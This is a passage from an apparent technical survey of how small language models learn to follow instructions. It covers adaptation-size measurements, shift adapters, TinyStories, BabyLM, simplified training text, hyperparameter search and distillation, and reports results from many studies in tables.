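The team measured instruction following in SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B with IFEval, which tests requirements that code can check. All three models reached their highest scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. SmolLM3 itself takes up about 6,000 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Most experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the mid-training that gives Olmo 3 most of its instruction data.

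They also adapted models before and after each stage of training. With random parameters, no program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on IFEval above 26.6%. That score may overstate its ability, since nonsense can satisfy requirements such as avoiding commas. After pretraining, the best score was 68.5%, which required a program of about 25 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training therefore reduced the amount that had to be added from megabytes to about a kilobyte.

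Some of this reduction may come from training examples for IFEval, which were in the post-training data of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 49.6% to 70.5%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach. Either it added some ability, or the search missed better programs for the pretrained model.

On the GSM8K maths problems, the amount that must be added depends heavily on the model and the target score. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough for Olmo 3 32B to get 72.2% right. SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, roughly the size of the whole model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial, because they see no principled cutoff, so their measure makes the dispute more precise but can't settle it alone.

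### One vector per layer

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way of tuning a model with few new parameters. A model contains large tables of parameters, W, that transform its internal activity, z. LoRA leaves each W as it is and adds a second table, ΔW, made by multiplying two much narrower ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, split the effect of this addition into two parts:

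ΔW × z = ΔW × (average z) + ΔW × (z − average z)

The first part is the same for every input and the second varies. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the improvement from LoRA. Removing it still left 61%, so both parts contribute and their contributions overlap.

They then trained a constant change directly, using a "shift adapter" that adds one vector, or list of numbers, per layer to the model's activity at every token. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746 with the vectors, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 without either. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors contain about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA tables 9.2 million.

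The vectors are the same for every input, so the original model alone must distinguish one question from another. Gröger and colleagues conclude that this model already has the necessary abilities and that adaptation only puts them to use.

Results on arbitrary rules, which no model could have learned in pretraining, complicate this conclusion. One rule was a letter cipher, and another was a random table that assigned an answer to each word. Keeping only the constant part of LoRA preserved 74% of the improvement on these rules, compared with 92% on rules the models could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input. But vectors trained directly on the arbitrary rules did as well as LoRA. A constant vector can therefore store new information, so its success alone does not prove that the model already had the ability. Gröger and colleagues distinguish new information from existing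 abilities by testing on inputs absent from the training data.

The evidence about instruction following is also indirect, because the 17 tasks test knowledge and reasoning, and 15 of the 18 models were already instruction-tuned. The other three gave similar results when the team kept only the constant part of LoRA. The constant part also preserved 88% of the improvement in behaviours such as answering in a given language, persona or format.

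Small additions worked only after enough pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens.

### The case for more tuning data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, dispute that a few examples are enough. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and found that scores followed a power law:

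score = a × D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and dataset. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). The table gives the scores that these constants imply for Llama-3-8B. Conifer and Dolly are instruction datasets, and Conifer contains detailed requirements like those in IFEval.

| Tuning data and test | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
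|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, GSM8K | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Conifer, IFEval | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Dolly, IFEval | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Scores were still rising at 5,000 examples, but each added example raised them less. The gain on IFEval depended strongly on the data, and Conifer's advantage probably comes partly from practice with requests similar to IFEval's. A power law can't continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%. Raghavendra and colleagues found the pattern less consistent for instruction following than for maths and other reasoning.

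GPT-4o classified the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling by 100 examples, which agrees with the original hypothesis, but reasoning errors continued to fall with more data. The later gains in maths therefore came from something other than learning how to format an answer.

They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one tuned on 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K problems right and the maths version 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. This is a serious problem for the evidence from LIMA and URIAL, most of which consists of such preferences. On questions that combine two facts, however, GPT-4o more often preferred the more accurate model.

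Tuning can also add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023. They then asked it questions that required a further reasoning step, such as naming that artist's father. The model got 37% right, or 55% if they had first tuned it to answer other questions step by step. This doesn't contradict LIMA, which claimed only that almost all knowledge comes from pretraining.

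The two sides are partly answering different questions, so both can be right. Raghavendra and colleagues show that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can reach a high score with little added information, even if the highest possible score requires much more. Raghavendra and colleagues also allow that reasoning may improve after tuning either because the model gains a new ability or because it uses an old one better.

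Their results also show that the same tuning data produces better instruction following in a larger base model. With 1,000 Conifer examples, their constants imply IFEval scores of about 35% for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 46% with 13 billion and 60% with 70 billion. Llama-3-8B reaches about 56%, so an improved small model can make up most of the difference between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

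### Prompting and tuning in smaller models

Lin and colleagues tested only models with at least 7 billion parameters. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tried URIAL on smaller models from Meta's Llama 3 family and the European project EuroLLM. GPT-4o graded the answers on the same 1-to-5 scale, and the averages below exclude safety scores.

| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
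|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL raised the small models' scores by more points than the larger models' scores, but the small models still scored much lower. The average gap between URIAL and the tuned versions was 0.9 points for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Using six examples instead of three narrowed the gap for both small models, to 0.1 for EuroLLM 1.7B and 1.3 for Llama 3.2 1B, but using 24 made both models worse.

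The small base models also made errors that ruined an answer, such as writing without end or producing unrequested code. Without examples, these errors occurred in 24% of answers from Llama 3.2 1B and 37% from EuroLLM 1.7B. URIAL reduced the rate for Llama 3.2 1B to 13%, which was still higher than the tuned version's rate.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that tuning holds up better than prompting as models shrink. But their comparison is biased towards tuning, because the developers tuned the models on far more examples than the three given in the prompts. The Llama models had also been trained on people's preferences, unlike the EuroLLM models, which may explain why the gap was so much wider for Llama. A fairer test would use the same few examples to prompt a small model and to tune it, as Zhao and colleagues did with larger models.

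Almost all the base models in these experiments have at least a billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or more. The few smaller ones are in Gröger and colleagues' study, which is mainly about models that could already follow instructions. Many recent base models were also trained on instructions before any tuning, so a small addition may only bring out what the model had already learned. The OLMo experiments avoid that problem, but they used models with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a thousand examples, or three rules, would make a model with 100 million follow instructions.

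## Training small models from scratch on simpler or less text

A small team can afford to train a model with about 100 million parameters or fewer from scratch, so it can choose all of the training text. Some researchers have simplified the text to test whether small models fail because ordinary writing covers too many words and subjects. Others have kept natural language but limited it to roughly as much as a child hears, to find out how much text a model needs to learn a language.

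### Stories for three-year-olds

In early 2023, models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too hard for models of this size or whether the usual training text was too broad. A model that trains on Wikipedia, for example, has to learn many facts as well as grammar. To test this, they made a training set of short stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

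GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. These models repeat themselves when they get the same request many times, so Eldan and Li varied the request:

1. Pick a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient".
2. Pick some features at random, such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending.
3. Ask for a short story that includes all of these and uses only very simple words.

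Eldan and Li trained models with about 1 million to 80 million parameters on the results. Those with up to about 35 million parameters took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. To test the models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which broke off mid-sentence, and had each model complete each opening ten times. GPT-4 assessed the completions as though a school pupil had written them, then gave marks out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

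They also made TinyStories-Instruct, a version in which instructions come before each story. Each story has a random selection of instructions, which can list words to include, give a sentence to include, name features such as a plot twist, or summarise the plot. GPT-4 marked how well models trained on this version followed 50 new sets of instructions. The last column of the table gives those marks. Width is the number of values a model uses to represent a token.

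| Model | Layers | Width | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 8 | 64 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 | 4.34 |
| 2.5M | 8 | 128 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 | 6.87 |
| 8.3M | 8 | 256 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| 21M | 1 | 1,024 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 | 6.09 |
| 33M | 4 | 768 | 8.43 | 9.01 | 6.89 | 8.44 |
| GPT-2, 774M | | | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | | | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 | 9.31 |

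Grammar emerged at smaller model sizes than consistency. The 1-million-parameter model scored 70% of GPT-4's mark for grammar but only 45% for consistency, which rose steeply between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters. Creativity lagged behind grammar in the larger models. The 33-million-parameter model scored 96% of GPT-4's mark for grammar and 84% for creativity. Grammar also levelled off earliest within each training run.

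Instruction following depended on the number of layers as well as on model size. The 21-million-parameter model with one layer and the 8.3-million-parameter model with eight layers scored almost the same on grammar, but the one-layer model scored nearly two points lower on instruction following. Adding a second layer at the same width raised that score from 6.09 to 8.04. A transformer normally needs two layers to look up and copy an earlier token, which may explain part of this improvement.

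Eldan and Li also tried prompts that test one ability at a time. In one, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother refuses her a dog, and the model has to continue from "instead she asked". The 33-million-parameter model continued with "her dad for a cat", while the 2.5-million-parameter one had Lily ask her mother for a dog again. The completion from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, also involved a dog (a Chihuahua). Across such prompts, wider models' completions were more factually accurate, and deeper models' completions fit the story better.

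The comparison with GPT-2 favours the small models, because they trained on the same kind of text as the test, while GPT-2 trained on web pages. GPT-4 also helped write the training stories, so it may give high marks to prose like its own. The experiment is still strong evidence that a few million parameters are enough for fluent English on a narrow range of subjects. Eldan and Li compared the completions with the training stories and concluded that the models were not just copying them.

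The evidence about instructions is more limited. The 50 test sets were new, but they used the same four kinds of instruction, in the same layout, as the training stories. The test therefore shows that the models could follow new combinations of familiar instructions, but not that they could follow an unfamiliar kind, such as a request for a list of three fruits.

### Ordinary text without the rare words

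Researchers can select simple text from existing writing instead of having a large model write it. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) took a vocabulary of 21,036 words from recordings of speech to children. They then searched a large collection of web pages, books and other writing for passages with at most 1.5% of their words outside this vocabulary.

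They trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters on about 2.1 billion tokens of either restricted or ordinary text. Models trained on the restricted text generally did better on the tests. They then trained two models, with 100 million and 165 million parameters, on 22 billion tokens of restricted text and compared them with Pythia and Meta's OPT, two families of open models trained on ordinary text. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests, with and without the questions that contain words outside the vocabulary. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

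| Model | Original tests | Filtered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted text, 100M | 56% | 59% |
| Restricted text, 165M | 56% | 64% |
| Pythia 160M | 57% | 54% |
| Pythia 1B | 61% | 62% |
| OPT 350M | 60% | 64% |
| OPT 1.3B | 66% | 67% |
| Guessing | 45% | 45% |

On the filtered tests, the 165-million-parameter model did slightly better on average than Pythia 1B, a model six times its size. The lead depends on one test, RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 79% and Pythia 1B 50%. All the models' filtered RTE scores are multiples of one fourteenth, so the filter may have left as few as 14 questions. Without RTE, the small model averages 62% and Pythia 1B 63%. The small model matched the larger one within the restricted vocabulary but did not clearly beat it.

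The small model trained on restricted text was not better than Pythia 160M at grammar either. It scored 76% on the filtered version of BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, and Pythia scored 80%. Pythia had more than ten times as much training text, which may account for the gap. The small model was much better at choosing the likely cause or effect of an everyday event, scoring 83% to Pythia's 61%.

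Adding four solved examples to the prompt lowered the 165-million-parameter model's average score on seven of the filtered tests from 62% to 54%. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that learning from examples in the prompt needs a larger model even when the language is simpler. They did not try instruction tuning.

### Web pages in simple English

Children's stories are a single genre, and filtering text by vocabulary leaves many fragments of longer texts. In *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025) tried to avoid both problems by having GPT-4 rewrite ordinary training text. They started with 100 million tokens of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, textbooks, conversation, code and mathematics, and ended with 71 million.

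GPT-4 had to use simple grammar and keep to the 2,000 most common words. It also replaced people's names with names from a short list, made exact dates vague, removed advertisements and left the mathematics unchanged. A headline about Barry Gibb re-recording the Bee Gees' songs became one about "Mr. Benjamin and friends" singing old songs.

The team trained models with 14 million parameters on the original or the simplified text, then tuned each on an original or simplified set of instructions with answers. The simplified instruction set had about 7 million tokens. The team tested the models on 1,594 questions in simple language, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 5 for grammar, coherence and how well it addressed the question.

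| Pretraining text | Tuning text | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Original | Simplified | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Simplified | Simplified | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Simplified | Original | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Simplified pretraining text helped with either set of instructions, but even the best model gave poor answers. Its lead over the others may be misleading. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the model's tendency to reply that, as an AI, it could not do what the user asked. Those replies were at least grammatical, while the other models sometimes produced jumbled words.

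The models also did worse on unfamiliar questions. The best one averaged 4.2 points on questions very similar to some in the tuning data and 3.4 on the least similar ones. The test's simple wording favoured models trained on simple text, so their small advantage might not carry over to ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that 71 million tokens are too few for a model of about this size to learn to follow instructions, which is a more careful claim than that 14 million parameters are too few. They list the TinyStories training set at 472 million tokens, more than six times as much text, all in one genre. An 8.3-million-parameter model trained on stories with instructions scored 7.92 out of 10 for following the instructions. The graders' scales differ, but the TinyStories models were also trained on far more text for a much narrower task.

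### What simpler text leaves out

Each method of simplifying text removes something that a user might want. A model trained on TinyStories has no adult vocabulary and very few facts. The rewriting in TinyHelen removed the names and dates that make up much of general knowledge. The vocabulary filter removed whole subjects, and less than 0.1% of the remaining text came from Wikipedia. These results fit the theory that models learn discrete units of knowledge, so that a small model can be good at a narrow range of text but cannot cover a wide one.

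A small model trained on a large model's text also benefits from the large model's training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already learned grammar and storytelling from a vast amount of human writing, so they could generate clean, coherent examples that are rare on the web. A full account of the resources needed to produce such a small model therefore includes those used to train the large one. Distillation transfers a large model's abilities more directly.

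The experiment with filtered text did not have this help, and it showed a smaller advantage. When GPT-4 graded story continuations, the 165-million-parameter model did about as well in grammar and creativity as a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. By contrast, a 2.5-million-parameter TinyStories model scored higher than the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The close match between training and test stories probably explains much of TinyStories' larger advantage, and the quality of the machine-written text may explain some of the rest.

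### The BabyLM challenge

Children hear about 2 million to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13, while Meta trained Llama 2, a typical large model of 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. The BabyLM challenge is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best model on 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (the Strict-Small track). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first year drew 31 papers and 162 models. About 56% of the organisers' corpus is transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles, and about 5% is speech addressed to children.

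The first winner, ELC-BERT, was a variant of BERT, Google's model that fills in hidden words. Each of its layers can draw on a combination of all the earlier layers instead of mainly the one before. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. The table compares their BLiMP scores with those of larger models and people. The organisers trained the baseline, OPT-125M, on the same text.

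| Model | Training text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 10M words | 63% |
| ELC-BERT | 10M words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10M words | 81% |
| OPT-125M | 100M words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 100M words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | 100M words | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% |

Models trained on 100 million words matched Llama 2, which was trained on roughly 20,000 times as much text. The comparison favours the small models in two ways. The organisers removed test sentences containing words that were rare in the 10-million-word corpus, and BERT-style models see the words on both sides of the one they are scoring, while Llama 2 sees only the words before it. The small models are good at judging sentences, but models trained only to fill in gaps are poorly suited to writing answers.

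Models that learned grammar well did not also learn to use prompts. When the BabyLM organisers tested their baseline models on broader language understanding with prompts alone, the scores were often no better than guessing, so they trained every entry further on each task before testing it. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 competition, still describes in-context learning as hard to achieve in models of this kind.

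Many entrants in 2023 tried curriculum learning, which trains a model on simple text before harder text. This rarely helped. More successful methods adjusted the training to the model's progress. For example, the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words learned by predicting hidden words, and its training gradually shifted from words it could already predict to harder ones.

Until 2025, entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked, and in the 2024 competition, entries with more training compute did better. The organisers now allow about ten passes, or 1 billion words in the Strict track. A child does not hear every sentence ten times, so even these models get more training than the 100-million-word limit suggests.

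The 2025 competition also had an interaction track, in which a larger model could write text for the small one or give feedback on its output. None of its entries beat the best models in the Strict track. In the track for models trained on images as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' baselines. Both tracks drew few entries, so these results are weak evidence that interaction or images cannot help. In 2026 the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

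An AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the model that led the public Strict-Small ranking on 8 September 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system chose its own experiments and used the results to improve the model. One change was to hide more of the words near the one to be predicted, so that the model had to use information from further back. For example, if a text mentions that a key has moved from a drawer to a box, a model that relies on nearby words may still predict that the key is in the drawer.

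That model's overall score of 42.25 averages nine measures, including how well its predictions match human reading times. The leading entries did worst on the abilities furthest from grammar. Ten of them scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP but only 17% to 29% on tracking objects as they move. On physical common sense they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. The rules and the testing software have changed since 2023, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of earlier winners.

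### The best size for a fixed amount of text

A larger model usually has a lower loss when it has unlimited text to train on, but it can memorise the training examples and do worse on new sentences when text is limited. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) measured this by training models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words, with ten passes through the text.

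The best model size depended on both the ability tested and the amount of text. BLiMP scores rose with size at first and then mostly levelled off. Scores on COMPS, which tests whether a model knows the properties of things and can apply them to related things, kept improving at larger sizes when the model was trained on 50 million words or more. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that COMPS depends more on memorised knowledge, which takes up parameters, and this is consistent with the idea that facts need more parameters than grammar.

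They also tried running a single layer many times in place of many different layers, which adds computation without adding many parameters. Trained on 10 million words, a model of this kind with 27.6 million parameters averaged 46.2% on three tests, compared with 45.1% for the best ordinary model. Trained on 100 million words, a version with 124 million parameters beat an ordinary 1.2-billion-parameter model on BLiMP but did worse on COMPS. Someone with little text but plenty of computing power can therefore use this method to improve a small model's grammar without making it larger, though it may not improve the model's knowledge.

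### What the small models learn about syntax

Linguists have long debated how children learn grammar from so few examples. Noam Chomsky argued that experience alone is not enough and that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. A language model starts with no such constraints, so a model that learned grammar from no more words than a child encounters would count against this argument.

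*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the BabyLM results and related studies and concluded that no model has done so yet. The best BLiMP score is 86%, close to the 88.6% that individual people score. But each person judged only 335 pairs, and their majority vote matches the answer key about 96% of the time, which may be the fairer standard.

The models did much worse on the rarer constructions at the centre of the debate. For example, English speakers say "who do you wanna see?" but not "who do you wanna win?", although few children have probably heard anyone explain the difference. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of such contrasts, where guessing would score 50%. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

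The MSGS test measures which of two rules a model learns when both fit its training examples. For example, a model could learn to separate sentences like "The big dog barked" from sentences like "A dog barked" by looking for an adjective, which is a grammatical rule, or for the word "the", which is a surface rule. Its answers on new sentences like "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", show which rule it learned. On a scale from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the grammatical rule), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, and Llama 2 scored 0.26. According to Bazin and colleagues, most other entries leaned towards the surface rule.

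The source of the text made little difference. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia, although in another study a more child-like corpus did better than Wikipedia. Models learned much of what BLiMP tests from the first 10 million words, so more text helped less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues take the small effect of child-directed speech as a sign that models and children learn differently.

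That conclusion depends partly on how well the tests distinguish between models. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The models' BLiMP scores reached about 80% after 10 to 25 billion tokens and then hardly moved, while other skills, such as reading comprehension and forming words correctly, kept improving until the end of training.

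Cheng and colleagues also found that the first text a model trains on could affect those other skills. They trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of logical proofs written in symbols, with no English, before training it on web text. It finished with an average of 87.4% on 17 skills, compared with 77.3% for a model that started with web text, but the two models' BLiMP scores stayed close. A difference between two training corpora could be just as hard to see in BLiMP scores.

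The failures on rare constructions do not prove that children need innate grammar either, as Bazin and colleagues acknowledge. Small transformers can learn the English rule for forming questions, since most of the six-layer models that Zhao and colleagues trained directly on that task learned it. Models trained on general text may fail because they see too few informative examples or settle on the wrong rule by chance.

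### Instruction tuning after 100 million words

Most BabyLM entries are base models. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) tested whether instruction tuning helps such models. They trained two next-token prediction models, with 100 million and 140 million parameters, for eight passes over about 91 million words.

They prepared two kinds of tuning data. For the first, they split transcripts of telephone conversations into 38,802 pairs of a remark and its reply. For the second, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote three questions and simple answers about each article from Simple Wikipedia. They tuned some models on a mixture of the two kinds and others on one kind followed by the other.

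The models then received further training on individual tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On every task, at least one instruction-tuned model did better than the model without instruction tuning. This is weak evidence that instruction tuning helps, because with several tuned models, one would often do better by chance. Stronger evidence is that the two models trained on conversations and questions one after the other were the only ones with above-average results on every task.

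The gains did not carry over consistently to tasks the models were tested on without further training, including BLiMP, basic world knowledge and object tracking. Some tuned models did better than the original and others did worse, with no clear trend, even though tuning had trained them on an extra 180 million words. Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning makes small models better at a particular kind of exchange but weakens their more general language ability. The smaller LaMDA models of 2021 also did worse on unfamiliar tasks after tuning.

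The study does not establish whether the tuned models could follow instructions, because none of the tests involved holding a conversation or carrying out a request. Most of the tests that involved no further training compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. Instruction tuning might have made the models much better at answering questions without changing the results of those comparisons.

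### Failures caused by training settings

A small model can also fail because its developers chose the wrong training settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie and colleagues measured this risk by training models of different sizes with many random combinations of settings. They then checked whether the best result at each size followed a scaling law, the regular fall in loss as models and training text grow.

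They estimated the law from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it on larger ones, with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings per size, no law was visible, because poorly chosen settings hid the effect of size. With 16 combinations the pattern was still unreliable, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. The estimate became accurate only with 256.

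Small models need a longer search because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest loss. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. From these shares we can calculate the chance that a random search finds at least one good combination:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − share of good combinations)^(number tried)

With four tries, the chance of finding good settings is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. If one team tries four combinations of settings on the smaller model and another tries four on the larger one, they could therefore conclude that the smaller model lacks an ability when the first team just hadn't found good settings.

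This affects how much we can conclude from the failures in the other experiments. Capone and colleagues used a single set of tuning settings for both models, so other settings might have produced larger gains. In BabyLM, differences in model design and settings together gave ELC-BERT a BLiMP score 17 points higher than the organisers' baseline after training on the same 10 million words.

A thorough search is practical at small sizes because training a 1-billion-parameter model once takes about as much compute as training a 34-million-parameter model 1,024 times, if the amount of text grows with the model. Even with a thorough search, small experiments cannot reliably predict the loss of much larger models. When Lourie and colleagues estimated the scaling law several times from separate groups of 128 runs per size, the estimates agreed near the sizes tested but diverged far beyond them.

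Their method also compares models by loss, which is a fair guide to ability only when all the models train on the same text. To learn whether simpler text helps, a team would have to search for good settings separately for each kind of text, then test the models' abilities directly.

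## Training small models on the output of large ones

The TinyStories models learned from text that larger models had written. Developers also train general-purpose small models this way, which is called distillation. The small model is called the student and the large one the teacher. The three main methods differ in where the training text comes from and how much information the student gets from each token.

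### The three methods

**Tuning on written answers** is ordinary instruction tuning, except that the teacher writes the answers:

1. Collect instructions, or have a large model write them.
2. Have the teacher answer each one, and save the text.
3. Tune the student on the instructions and the saved answers.

The teacher answers each instruction only once. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the method works even with a commercial model whose parameters are secret. But the text shows only which token the teacher produced at each position, so the student doesn't learn which others would have been almost as good.

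**Matching probabilities** adds that information. The two models read the same text, and at every position each gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises this sum over the vocabulary, averaged over positions:

−Σ (teacher's probability of a token) × log(student's probability of that token)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has three words.

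| | sofa | rug | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the next word is "sofa", ordinary training gives both students the same loss, −log 0.70, or 0.36. Training to match the teacher's probabilities gives student A a loss of 0.75 and student B a loss of 1.07, because B gives too little probability to a sensible alternative and too much to an absurd one. A's loss is the lowest possible here, and it is above zero because the teacher spreads its probability over more than one word.

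Some developers also divide both models' raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 gives unlikely words more weight. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best student models with a temperature of 1. They also found that training on the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as the best mixture of that and ordinary next-token training.

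**On-policy distillation** addresses a weakness of both other methods, which train the student on text that people or the teacher wrote. When the student later answers by itself, it has to continue its own text. If it begins an answer badly, it must go on from a beginning that the teacher would probably never have written, and its training may have included nothing similar. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers instead:

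1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token after what the student has written so far.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The usual loss, again averaged over positions, is

Σ (student's probability of a token) × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

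For student B this comes to 0.32, the same amount by which B's earlier loss exceeded the minimum. But matching the teacher's probabilities on existing text penalises B mainly for giving "rug" too little probability, while the on-policy loss penalises B mainly for giving "moon" too much. The on-policy loss therefore puts more pressure on a student to stop writing things the teacher would not write.

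*DIAL* (2026) used on-policy distillation to control how strictly a model follows an instruction. It worked best with a symmetric compromise between the usual on-policy loss and a loss weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The usual loss alone did slightly worse, and the teacher-weighted loss alone did much worse.

### The first copies of ChatGPT

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on about 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) used about 50 times as many examples and much smaller student models in *LaMini-LM*. They took 1.4 million instructions from existing collections and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write another 1.1 million. They typically showed it three examples and asked for 10 or 20 new instructions. For part of the set, they also supplied topics from a list of 3,500 Wikipedia categories,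 because the model repeated itself without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered all 2.58 million instructions.

Wu and colleagues tuned 17 student models with 61 million to 7 billion parameters. On 15 academic language tasks, a student with 248 million parameters did about as well as LLaMA-7B. This result is weak evidence about distillation, because LLaMA-7B had no instruction tuning and the student started from Flan-T5, which Google had already tuned on many such tasks.

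A better comparison is between T5 models before and after tuning on different samples of 52,000 examples. The 61-million-parameter model averaged 44.4% before tuning and between 43.1% and 46.5% afterwards, so no sample made much difference. The 738-million-parameter model started at 52.9% and ended between 47.3% and 58.1%, depending on the sample. Examples based on academic datasets helped most with the academic tasks, while examples modelled on everyday requests had more effect on human ratings. The raters still found a large gap between the students and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

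### Format and tone

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had shared online. The untuned models often ignored instructions, while the tuned ones stayed on task. In blind comparisons on 255 requests, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

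The students also came to write like ChatGPT. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect.

| | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
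| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Students needed the least data to learn tone. They also learned to decline toxic prompts in much the same way as ChatGPT, though this depends on the starting model. When Wu and colleagues tested their students on 1,000 toxic prompts, tuning lowered the number of toxic continuations from 138 to 71 for LLaMA-7B but raised it from 25 to 46 for the smallest Flan-T5.

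### Facts

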